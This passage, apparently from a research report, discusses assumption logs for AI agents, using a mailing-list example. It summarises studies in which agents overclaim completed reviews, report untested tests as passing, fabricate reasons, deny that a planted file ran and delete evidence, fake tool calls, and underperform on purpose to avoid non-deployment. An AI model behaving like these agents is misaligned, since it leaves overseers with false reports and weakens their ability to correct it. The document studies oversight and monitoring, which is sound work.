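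An agent that tidies a mailing list would probably not count as high-risk. Even if it did, a record of its queries and deletions could plausibly satisfy Article 12 without mentioning A2.

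## Does the log match what the agent did?

A log can have every field filled in and still misdescribe the agent's work. In the mailing list example, it could mislead the manager in three ways:

- An assumption is missing. The agent relied on A3, that the orders table holds every purchase, but wrote no entry for it.
- The agent reported an assumption but didn't act on it. The entry for A2 gives the meaning of "remove" as stopping the mailings, but the agent deleted the records.
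- The agent invented a reason afterwards. The entry for A1 explains that the agent chose 12 months because the company's sales reports use that period, but the agent never opened a sales report.

Anyone who compared the log with the action trace could find the deletions and the unopened sales reports. The missing entry is harder to notice because an assumption is not an action, so it has no line of its own in the trace.

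### How much of their work agents report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' reports with their traces in a collection of 5,851 real sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public record of developers' work with coding agents. A language model divided each agent's final message into separate claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action in the trace. Their omission score is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

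omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the trace)

Suppose the mailing list agent made 20 tool calls and reported that it had queried the orders table and deleted 1,140 records. If each claim matches one call, omission is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. The average across 5,115 sessions was 0.906, so a report referred to about one action in eleven. The researchers also had a model read each report without the trace and list the kinds of action it implied, such as reading files or running commands. Compared with the traces, these lists had an average F1 of 0.20, so a reader could recover roughly a fifth of the trace from the report.

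Both figures depend heavily on length. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so at those lengths omission could not fall below 0.93, however well the agent chose its claims. A reader who listed four actions, all of the right kind, would get an F1 of only 0.13. A more informative result is that omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so high omission is a weak sign that the code needs correcting.

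A report can have a low omission score and still be a poor assumption log. If the agent listed all 20 calls, omission would be zero, but the manager still wouldn't learn about A3. If it mentioned only the deletion but stated all four assumptions, omission would be 0.95, and the report would be much more useful to her. The researchers sorted claims into actions, outcomes and things the agent had not done, with no category for assumptions, so their figures don't estimate how many assumptions agents leave out.

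Their results on plans are more relevant to a log. For 2,327 sessions, they measured how much of the reported sequence of actions appeared in the agent's stated plan, then subtracted how much appeared in the trace. For example, suppose an agent plans to read the code, change it and run the tests, but never runs them. If it reports all three steps, the plan contains 3/3 of the reported steps and the trace contains 2/3, a difference of 0.33 in favour of the plan.

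The median difference was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation may come from the method, since a trace with few kinds of action will match both the plan and the report poorly. Adjusting for the lengths of the three records barely changed the result, though. An agent that planned to stop the mailings but deleted the records instead might easily write the wrong entry for A2.

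Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims, but drew no conclusions from the result. With a model's help, they classified 35.3% of the claims as unsupported by the trace. When they checked 99 of the model's judgments by hand, they accepted 36% of the claims, while the model had accepted 67%. Its agreement with them was not much better than chance. In one claim they rejected, the agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. Because the model accepted too many claims, the true share of unsupported claims is probably higher than 35.3%.

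### Claims that the trace contradicts

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 annotated reports from SWE-chat. The paper also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Another 12% were faulty technical explanations, the category closest to invented reasons.

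In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated version of its host program. The test passed, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it, the plugin hung. The agent had assumed that the real program would behave like the simulated one, but reported this as established. An assumption log would need to list it as unconfirmed.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided most questions of judgement by counting files. They asked agents using twelve models to review sets of documents or code and to report how they had scoped the review. Software then checked which files the agents had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent read even one line of it, but agents still missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed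 a complete review, and in another 27% it didn't disclose that it had missed anything.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted the gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so these rates may not apply to ordinary work. Still, the agents had been asked about the scope of their review, much as an agent keeping a log would be asked about its assumptions, and most of those that hadn't opened every file didn't say so.

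Agents' admissions of partial completion or failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build other agents. The record contradicted nine of their reports, all of which claimed completion. All 21 admissions of partial completion or failure were correct. These numbers are small, but an overseer with little time should probably check entries marked "confirmed" before those marked "proposed".

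### Asking for a separate record

A structured record could in principle reveal what an agent leaves out of its prose. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) tested this with 100 synthetic agent logs. In each log, a first database query had returned results, but a broader second query had not. The user then asked a question that only the second query could answer. GPT-5.6 Sol had to answer it and, in the same response, fill in a record that included a section for anything unresolved.

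Only 29 of the 100 records mentioned the missing results, compared with five in a shorter format without that section. In 71 records, the model wrote that nothing remained open. In a second run, where Rocchia also examined the answers, 30 records mentioned the gap, but so did all 30 corresponding answers. The records therefore gave the reader no information about the gap that wasn't already in the answers.

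When Rocchia separately asked the model whether any tool call had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 logs in that check. A narrow question therefore worked much better than a general heading at getting the model to report the gap. Rocchia tested one model, at a low reasoning setting, in one scenario, and had designed the record format. Even so, a manager shouldn't treat "Open assumptions: none" as evidence that there are none.

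### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning reflects what influenced the answer, researchers ask the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint towards a wrong option the second time. The hint might be that a Stanford professor prefers that option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced the choice, and the researchers check the reasoning for any mention of the hint.

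*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models this way and found 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of them, with individual models ranging from 40% to 90%. These figures depend on the method. A second way of classifying the same cases gave 83% overall. Chen and colleagues (2025) had found 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young found 75% for DeepSeek-R1, with more explicit hints and broader criteria for acknowledgement.

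The models acknowledged hints least often, in 36% of cases, when the hint was that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. Similarly, an agent that reads its own old logs might keep the 12-month definition because it was in last month's entry, but give some other reason.

In a rough keyword search, Young found the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. The models had only been asked to select an option, which may explain the difference. A log based on the reasoning might still contain influences that a log based on the final message would miss. But only 11.5% of the SWE-chat sessions included any reasoning, usually in fragments of about 40 characters.

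An invented reason can do harm even when the assumption is reasonable. If the manager reads that the agent chose 12 months because the company's sales reports use that period, she may take it for company policy and not question it. The trace can disprove this reason by showing that the agent never opened the reports. If the agent did open them, the trace can't show whether they influenced it. The hint experiments suggest testing this by running several copies of the agent with sales reports that use six months instead. If the copies still choose 12, the reports probably weren't the reason. This test takes extra runs, so it would make sense only for the most important entries.

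### Training agents to report honestly

Training can make a model more likely to admit a hidden objective when questioned. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully stated whether its answer was correct. They then gave it longer tasks with a second objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when these cost far more, and told it to keep that objective confidential. The original model always denied having such an objective. Questioning the trained model identified the objective with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

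The training changed what the model admitted but not what it did, since it pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before. It also admitted them only when asked. The objective was written in its instructions, so it could identify what to disclose, unlike an agent with an unnoticed assumption.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method closer to an assumption log. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a confession, a second output with three parts:

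1. a list of the explicit and implicit instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied
2. an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one
3. a list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls

An honest agent in the mailing list example could put A1 and A2 in the third part. During training, one reward depends on the quality of the answer and another depends only on the honesty of the confession. If the model cheats on the task and admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and also gets the reward for honesty.

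*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might favour honesty even if the model can fool the judge. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance. The model gets more reward on average by using the trick. A lie in the confession might also have a 50% chance of success, but admitting the trick is easy, and the model can point to the evidence. If the judge recognises an honest confession more than half the time, the model gets more reward on average by confessing honestly than by lying.

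OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words, and learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that were the wrong length. The judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour in a version of GPT-5 Thinking, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Because this is a share of all cases, the share of violations left unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

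The failures are discouraging for an assumption log because, according to OpenAI, almost all of them occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake, and those are the conditions that produce silent guesses. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer the confession's questions honestly but not raise matters that nobody thought to ask about. The judge can easily verify an admitted error, but to verify a confession of full compliance it would have to examine the whole answer.

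The reasons in a confession can also be incomplete. In one test, the model was told that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to perform badly on purpose. In most of the cases that counted as failures to confess, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept with fairly small-scale training. Other training for honesty has not solved the problem in practice. Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI had already rewarded its o3 model for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews, though it is unclear what honesty training they received.

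Training a model for honesty might also affect how it does its task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into a small set of added weights that stay switched off while the model works on the task.

### Who should write the log?

One reason to have the acting agent write the log is that it may know about choices that left no trace, such as a meaning of "remove" that it considered and rejected. But it can't report an assumption it never noticed, and it may describe what it planned instead of what it did. It is also a poor judge of its own work.

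A second model can review the work without having made the same plan. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the trace and look for the kinds of error they had found. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%. The instructions therefore matter a great deal. The choice of model may too, since the model in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study accepted many unsupported claims.

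Models do worse when they have to judge whether an explanation is correct. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three models some code, another model's analysis of its security, and the correct answer. The jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, and more often called them partially correct. It once unanimously accepted an explanation of a security flaw that was technically impossible. A second model is therefore more useful for checking whether an agent opened a sales report than for judging whether the agent's reason for using the report makes sense.

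FaithDetector also checks only claims that the agent made. To find assumptions that the agent left out of the log, a second model has to look for them in the work itself. AssumptionMiner takes this approach, and its best combination of models found about two-thirds of the assumptions. A second model from the same family as the agent may miss the same assumptions that the agent did.

Automatic logging records events whether or not the agent notices or mentions them. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) examined 62 trials in which agents triggered a planted file that ran in place of a genuine program module. The agents expressed awareness of a risk in 46 trials but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports. Three of those reports denied that the file had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. In some trials the agent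 had also deleted or overwritten the evidence in its workspace, so inspecting the finished work would not have been enough to establish what happened.

The agent must not be able to edit these records. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

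*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) proposes software that stores each tool call together with the agent's stated reasoning and flags departures from rules set by a person. For example, it could flag an agent that queries a database directly when the project requires queries to go through a separate component. The proposal has no evaluation yet. The agent would still supply the reasoning, so saving it automatically would not ensure that it is accurate.

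| Author of the log | Missing assumption | Assumption reported but not acted on | Reason invented afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | Can report what it noticed, including rejected alternatives | May repeat the mistake if it relies on its plan | Unreliable, even with training |
| Second model | Can find some that the agent never noticed | Good at this if it has the trace and precise instructions | Can reject a reason that the trace contradicts, but not confirm one |
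| Recording software | Can't recognise one, but can require an entry for certain actions | Records what happened, for someone to compare with the entry | Can show whether the agent opened the source it cites |

### Checking the entries

Some errors are easier to find if each entry comes with its own check. The manager's log might use these:

| Entry | What to look for in the trace | What to test |
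|---|---|---|
| A1: "inactive" means no purchase in the last 12 months, as in the sales reports | Whether the agent opened the reports, and which period it used in the query | Whether copies of the agent choose another period when the reports do |
| A2: "remove" means stop the mailings | Any delete command | Whether the number of customer records is the same as before |
| A3: the orders table holds every purchase | Which other sources of sales data the agent looked at | Whether the table's total matches the accounts |
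| A4: dates in the table are in UTC | Whether the agent read the database settings | Whether a test order gets the expected time |

The trace shows whether the agent acted on an entry, and the tests in the last three rows concern the world outside the log. If the agent followed A3, the trace will match the entry even if A3 is false, so only the comparison with the accounts would reveal the error.

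Software can also start from the agent's actions and require log entries for them. Besides requiring an entry before certain commands, it could require one for each table the agent uses as a source, answering the question "What might this table leave out?" Like Rocchia's direct question, this is narrow enough that the agent might answer it usefully. Even an agent that knew nothing about the shops would have to write something about the table's coverage, and the manager could correct it.

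It also matters when the agent writes an entry. If software saves the entry for A2 and locks it before the delete command runs, the agent can still be wrong or give a false reason, but it can't change its account to fit the result.

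## How can the log be kept short without hiding what matters?

Even a log with all the right entries fails if nobody reads it. Wu found an average of 3.8 assumptions per task, so twenty tasks would produce 76 entries, and an overseer who spends 30 seconds on each would need 38 minutes. Wu's tasks were only about 11 lines of code each. Longer programs probably contain fewer assumptions per line, because many choices repeat, but at the same rate 1,500 lines would produce more than 500 entries, which would take over four hours to read.

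An overseer may catch more errors by reading fewer entries. In an invented example, three of the log's 76 entries matter. If the overseer reads all 76, she skims and has a 30% chance of noticing each of the three. If she reads only the first ten in a ranked list, she has an 80% chance of noticing each important entry among them.

| What she reads | Important entries included | Important entries she catches, on average | Time |
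|---|---|---|---|
| All 76 entries | 3 | 0.9 | 38 minutes |
| Top ten, good ranking | 2 | 1.6 | 5 minutes |
| Top ten, poor ranking | 1 | 0.8 | 5 minutes |
| Ten entries at random | 0.4 on average | 0.3 | 5 minutes |

The short list catches more errors if it includes, on average, more than 37.5% of the important entries (0.3 ÷ 0.8). But catching more errors can save less time. Suppose one of the three important entries is A2, the assumption that "remove" means delete the customer's record. Missing that error wastes 1,000 minutes, while missing either of the others wastes 100. Reading the whole log then saves an average of 0.3 × 1,200 = 360 minutes. A top ten that includes the two smaller errors but leaves out A2 catches an average of 1.6 errors, but saves only 0.8 × 200 = 160 minutes.

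### Do people stop paying attention?

The example assumes that people notice less when they have more to read. Most of the evidence is about permission prompts, where an agent asks whether it may run a command or change a file. People who see too many prompts may start approving them without thinking, which researchers call approval fatigue.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, including some weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. A failure of user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the agent was about to do (a few reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.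 Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to fatigue, since a single session can produce hundreds of prompts. The reports can't show how often prompts prevent harm, because people rarely report accidents that were avoided.

Developers describe the same problem. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The paper also cites a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of its prompts, though a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness if most requests are reasonable.

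In the same survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut back on reading the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information, and 57.9% wanted a permanent record of what the agent had done. These answers are compatible because people can search a record after something goes wrong even if they don't read it every day. But if the marketing manager reads the record only afterwards, it can't stop the agent from deleting her customers. The answers are self-reported and come from volunteers, so the true figures could differ.

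An experiment from August 2026 gives a more complicated picture. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three designs:

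| Who decides | Prompts per person | Share of prompts for overreaching actions that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 10.0 | 46% |
| The person sets rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money | 10.9 | 67% |

The design with the most prompts had the lowest approval rate, so the experiment doesn't show that more prompts cause fatigue. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. The third design's rate is hard to compare with the others because its users saw only the overreaching actions that their own rules sent back to them.

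The first row matters more for a short log. People who saw every action described in plain language still approved two in five actions that went beyond the task. Some of them may have been happy with the extra help, since 88% of this group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Even so, the 80% chance of noticing an important entry in a short list may be optimistic. Participants also reported a high sense of control in all three designs, so an overseer's confidence is a poor measure of how well the log works.

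Results for permission prompts may not apply directly to log entries. An agent that asks permission for an action waits for an answer, but an agent that logs an assumption about the facts or the meaning of a request may carry on whether or not anyone reads the entry. A tired overseer has to click something to dismiss a prompt but can ignore a log, so neglect could be more common with logs. However, software can sort and combine log entries before anyone sees them, which is harder with prompts that arrive one at a time.

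### Ranking by harm, likelihood and reversibility

The calculation for choosing whether to ask, record or guess can also be used to rank entries. If the overseer is equally likely to recognise each error, the entries with the highest p(L − r) should come first. This is the chance that the assumption is wrong times the loss she avoids by catching it. With the same invented numbers as before, it is 180 minutes for A2, 9 for A1 (that "inactive" means no purchase in the last 12 months) and 1.5 for A4 (that the dates are in UTC). The agent would have to underestimate p for A2 by a factor of twenty before A2 ranked level with A1.

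A wrong estimate of the harm is more worrying. AssumptionMiner shows each entry as a green, amber or red card, depending on the severity the model assigned. A developer can change the rating, but is unlikely to look closely at a green card. Wu did not test whether the ratings matched the actual harm. In the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. This gives some reason to doubt the ratings, because an agent that doesn't recognise damage it has already done may not predict damage well either.

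A ranking also can't include an entry the agent never wrote. In Wu's tests, the models had more trouble extracting security and persistence assumptions than the common kinds, though there were only 13 assumptions of those first two kinds.

A fixed list of things the log must always show would give some protection against bad ratings. It might include deletions, payments, passwords and personal data. Practitioners already set similar limits. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights.

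Such a list would keep A2 visible, but not A3, the assumption that the orders table holds every purchase, because A3 looks like a harmless statement about a table. Ranking each entry by the most harmful action that depends on it could avoid this. The traceability links would show that the deletion depends on A3, so A3 would appear near the top with A2.

Software can make some actions reversible, so there is no need to rely on the agent's opinion of whether they can be undone. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden, harmful side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it, and in the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. Log entries about held changes can wait until the final review, so fewer entries need attention while the agent is working.

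This works only where the software can hold back the effect. Once an agent has read a password, nobody can undo that. YoloFS also covers only files, so it wouldn't stop the mailing list agent from deleting records in a database on another server. And the manager still has to check the changes in the final review, because any harmful ones accepted without looking will still take effect, only later.

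### Leaving out harmless ambiguities

Many phrases have several meanings but cause no trouble because every reader chooses the same one. Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011), in *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, call an ambiguity "nocuous" if readers interpret it differently and "innocuous" if they agree. They took 200 passages containing ambiguous pronouns from 11 requirements documents and had at least 13 people who worked in computing interpret each passage.

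One passage was "A prototype exists for this process and it will be examined for reuse". Grammatically, "it" could be the process, but everyone chose the prototype. Another passage described a schema that models the system behaviour "when it is in manual override mode". Seven people thought "it" was the schema, and six thought it was the system behaviour. A log that left out ambiguities everyone reads the same way, and showed those that people read differently, would be shorter and lose little.

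The people in charge have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate, and Yang and colleagues suggest tolerating less where failure would be more serious. The right level also depends on who the readers are. An ambiguity may do no harm among colleagues who know the subject but cause problems for a translator who doesn't.

Asking 13 people about every log entry would be impractical, so software would have to predict which entries readers would interpret differently. Yang and colleagues used the human judgements to train a program to do this. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes another approach. A language model translated each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine into formal logic five times, and another program checked whether the translations agreed. It flagged 12 of the 64. Some translations disagreed because one requirement covered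 flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another covered "200 to 400", so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200.

Logging only what such a check flags would shorten a log considerably, but repeated translations by one model can't show that people would agree. The model may make the same guess each time, as in Haing and colleagues' experiment. After the system clarified the wording of the dialysis requirements, all the translations agreed, but the new wording may still not have expressed what the original authors meant.

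*A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) tries to produce more varied readings by simulating people with different knowledge of the subject. A software engineer may take "real-time" to mean accurate to the millisecond, while someone else reads it more loosely. For the mailing list, the software could simulate a shop manager and an email marketer, who might well disagree about what makes a customer "inactive", though the simulated shop manager would need to know about the tills.

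The agent also shouldn't leave out an entry just because an instruction's wording looks clear. In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) asked 104 practitioners about 12 conditional clauses and found that the practitioners interpreted the clauses differently. Suppose the manager had written, "If a customer has bought nothing for 12 months, remove her." One reader might take this as the only reason to remove anyone, while another might also remove customers whose email addresses no longer worked.

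Even when readers really agree, a particular requester may have meant something else. In another of Yang and colleagues' passages, 12 of 13 readers chose the same meaning. If the manager were the thirteenth, the log would omit the entry she needed. This filter also makes sense only for choices of interpretation. The assumption "the orders table holds every purchase", for example, is false even though everyone understands it the same way.

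### Turning repeats into conventions

Logs are likely to contain many near-duplicate entries. Nearly all the assumptions in Wu's benchmark fall into four categories, such as how to respond to bad input. An agent that makes the same choice in every function could record it once, as a standing convention, and then report only the exceptions. If 30 of the 76 entries repeated the same five assumptions, merging them would leave 51 entries.

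Merging entries can make a mistake look smaller than it is. An error in A4 might waste 20 minutes if one report uses the dates, but 300 minutes if fifteen do. A merged entry should therefore show how many tasks depend on it, and its rank should reflect the total harm.

Someone also has to agree to the convention. An agent could infer agreement from past behaviour. Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, describe a coding agent that learns how often to check in with a developer. Hedwig's software scores each action the agent proposes, using features such as the size of the change and the developer's earlier approvals and denials. Depending on the score, it does one of three things:

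- It approves the action and mentions it only in a summary at the end of the session.
- It approves the action and shows one line about it.
- It stops and asks the developer.

A log could treat entries in much the same way, by hiding some, showing some as a single line and stopping for the rest.

The evidence for Hedwig comes from a small simulation of 11 changes to a program. With a cautious developer, Hedwig stopped for all four changes that needed review and for two that didn't. Claude Code, which was given the same preferences in the form of written rules, stopped for only two of the four. With a permissive developer, Hedwig stopped unnecessarily four times and Claude Code never did. Shukla and colleagues invented the developers' past decisions, and another model judged which changes needed review, so the simulation shows that Hedwig can adapt to a pattern of decisions but not that it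 learns what real developers want.

Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. If the manager hasn't objected to the 12-month definition in five logs, she may never have seen it. A convention should therefore start with an explicit "yes" from someone who can judge it.

People may hesitate to give one. In Yan's experiment, participants each set four rules to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Yan suggests that more specific rules might be easier to decide on in advance than broad ones, such as a rule about all spending. A convention that dates in one table are in UTC is much narrower, and the database administrator can check it.

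The convention also needs a stated scope. A 12-month limit might be sensible for a newsletter, but an agent that later applied it to customers' warranty records could delete information the company still needs.

### Choosing the reader and the moment

The company can shorten each person's log by dividing the entries among several people. If four people share the 76 entries equally, each needs less than ten minutes. The total reading time stays the same, but the readers may catch more errors if each entry goes to someone who knows its subject. Suppose A1 and A4 are both false. The manager has an 80% chance of recognising the error in A1 and a 5% chance for A4, while the database administrator has a 5% chance for A1 and an 80% chance for A4. If the manager reads both entries alone, he or she catches 0.85 errors on average. If the manager reads A1 and the administrator reads A4, they catch 1.6.

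Sending entries to people by type, as the Assumptions Management System did, could send A3 to the wrong person. Because the entry mentions a database table, software might send it to the database administrator, who could confirm that the table has no missing rows without knowing that the shops use another system. Entries that a harmful action depends on could go to two people with different knowledge. This would add some reading, and it isn't possible for a person who works alone with an agent.

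Each reader could start with one line per entry and open the details only when necessary. That line needs to include the action's consequence. "Deletes 1,140 customer records; no backup confirmed" would give the manager a reason to look further, whereas "Cleans up inactive customers" would not. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend making important actions and unexpected behaviour easier to find instead of just showing more information. The log should also show the number of hidden entries and make them searchable, or the manager may think the ten she sees are the only ones.

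When the agent checks in also matters. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 developers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two others preferred it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. Shukla and colleagues also cite a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. The check-ins people prefer may not be the ones that catch the most errors.

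A milestone report helps only if it comes before the harm. For the mailing list, the agent should report after it has selected the 1,140 customers and before it deletes anything. A report at the end of the task would be just as short, but too late for A2. It also helps to avoid reporting in the last hours before a deadline. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about having three hours to deliver some work and deciding not to read any of it.

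### Checking the hidden entries

Any of these filters can hide an entry that matters, and the overseer will not discover this by reading the entries that remain. To audit the filters, the company could have software pick a few hidden entries at random from each batch for someone to check carefully. Reviewing the top ten entries at 30 seconds each and five hidden ones at two minutes each would take 15 minutes instead of 38.

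If one of the 66 hidden entries matters, a sample of five has an 8% chance of including it, so the audit will rarely catch a particular mistake in time. It is more useful for measuring, over several batches, how often the filter hides entries that matter. After ten batches, the reviewer will have checked 50 of 660 hidden entries. If ten of the 660 mattered, the reviewer would have about a 55% chance of finding at least one. If the reviewer finds none, as many as about 6% of the hidden entries, or nearly 40, could still matter (at 95% confidence), so a few clean audits are weak evidence that the filter is safe.

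The company could sample more heavily from entries about security, deletions and sources of data, where a mistake would do the most harm. It should still sample some entries from other categories, because the filter may fail in unexpected ways. When the audit finds an important entry, the reviewer should search for others like it. If the sample includes A3, for example, the reviewer should check every hidden entry about what a table contains.

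The software could also mix the sampled entries into the top ten without marking them, so that the overseer reads them with the same attention. The company could occasionally add an entry it knows to be false, to measure how often she notices an error and replace the invented 30% and 80% with real figures. She should know that the company does this, and the software should reveal each false entry afterwards so that nobody acts on it.

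Sampling the log can't find assumptions the agent never recorded. For a few tasks, someone who hasn't seen the log could examine the finished work, list the assumptions behind it and then compare that list with the log. If A3 is on the list but not in the log, a better ranking would not have helped, and the company needs to improve how the agent finds its assumptions.

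## Do people oversee agents better when assumptions are shown to them?

A short and accurate log is only worth having if the overseer makes better decisions with it than without it. "Better" can mean several things, which researchers measure separately:

- errors found: the share of faulty work that the overseer rejects or corrects
- correct work rejected: the share of sound work that she sends back
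- time: how long she takes to decide
- calibration: how well her confidence matches her accuracy (if she is 90% sure of each of ten results, about nine should be right)

No single measure of oversight is enough. A marketing manager could catch every error by rejecting everything, or finish in seconds and never send back good work by approving everything. Her calibration, or how well her confidence matches her accuracy, also matters because confidence affects what she does next. If she misses an error but feels unsure, she may still ask a colleague before the agent deletes anything.

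### A test with twelve people

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an assumption log. It reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants used the agent with its normal display, which lists every step with summaries in between. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed the estimate. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two people noticed.

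The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. Participants saw a question, the agent's answer and one of the summaries, and judged whether the answer was correct.

| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
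| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but each summary came with different questions, and the questions that came with the specification may have been easier. Each percentage for wrong answers is also based on only about 23 judgements, so the specification's lead over the citation is a difference of three judgements.

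For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full display. They marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

The report of the study gives averages instead of counts, but only one set of counts fits them, and it makes the result easier to see:

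| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.1 | 4.7 |

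The new interface did not help people catch more errors. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because nobody rejected a correct answer.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old interface, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a correct one (3.6 against 5.1), so a low score was a useful warning. With the new interface, the two scores were almost the same, so a low score no longer helped to identify wrong answers.

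### What samples this small can show

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. For example, people who caught an error did so 41.2 seconds faster on average with the new interface. Dividing this by the standard deviation, about 61.7 seconds, gives 0.67. Small samples tend to exaggerate this ratio, so Hedges' g multiplies it by a correction factor, here about 0.97, which gives 0.65. The result is written as −0.65 because the time fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

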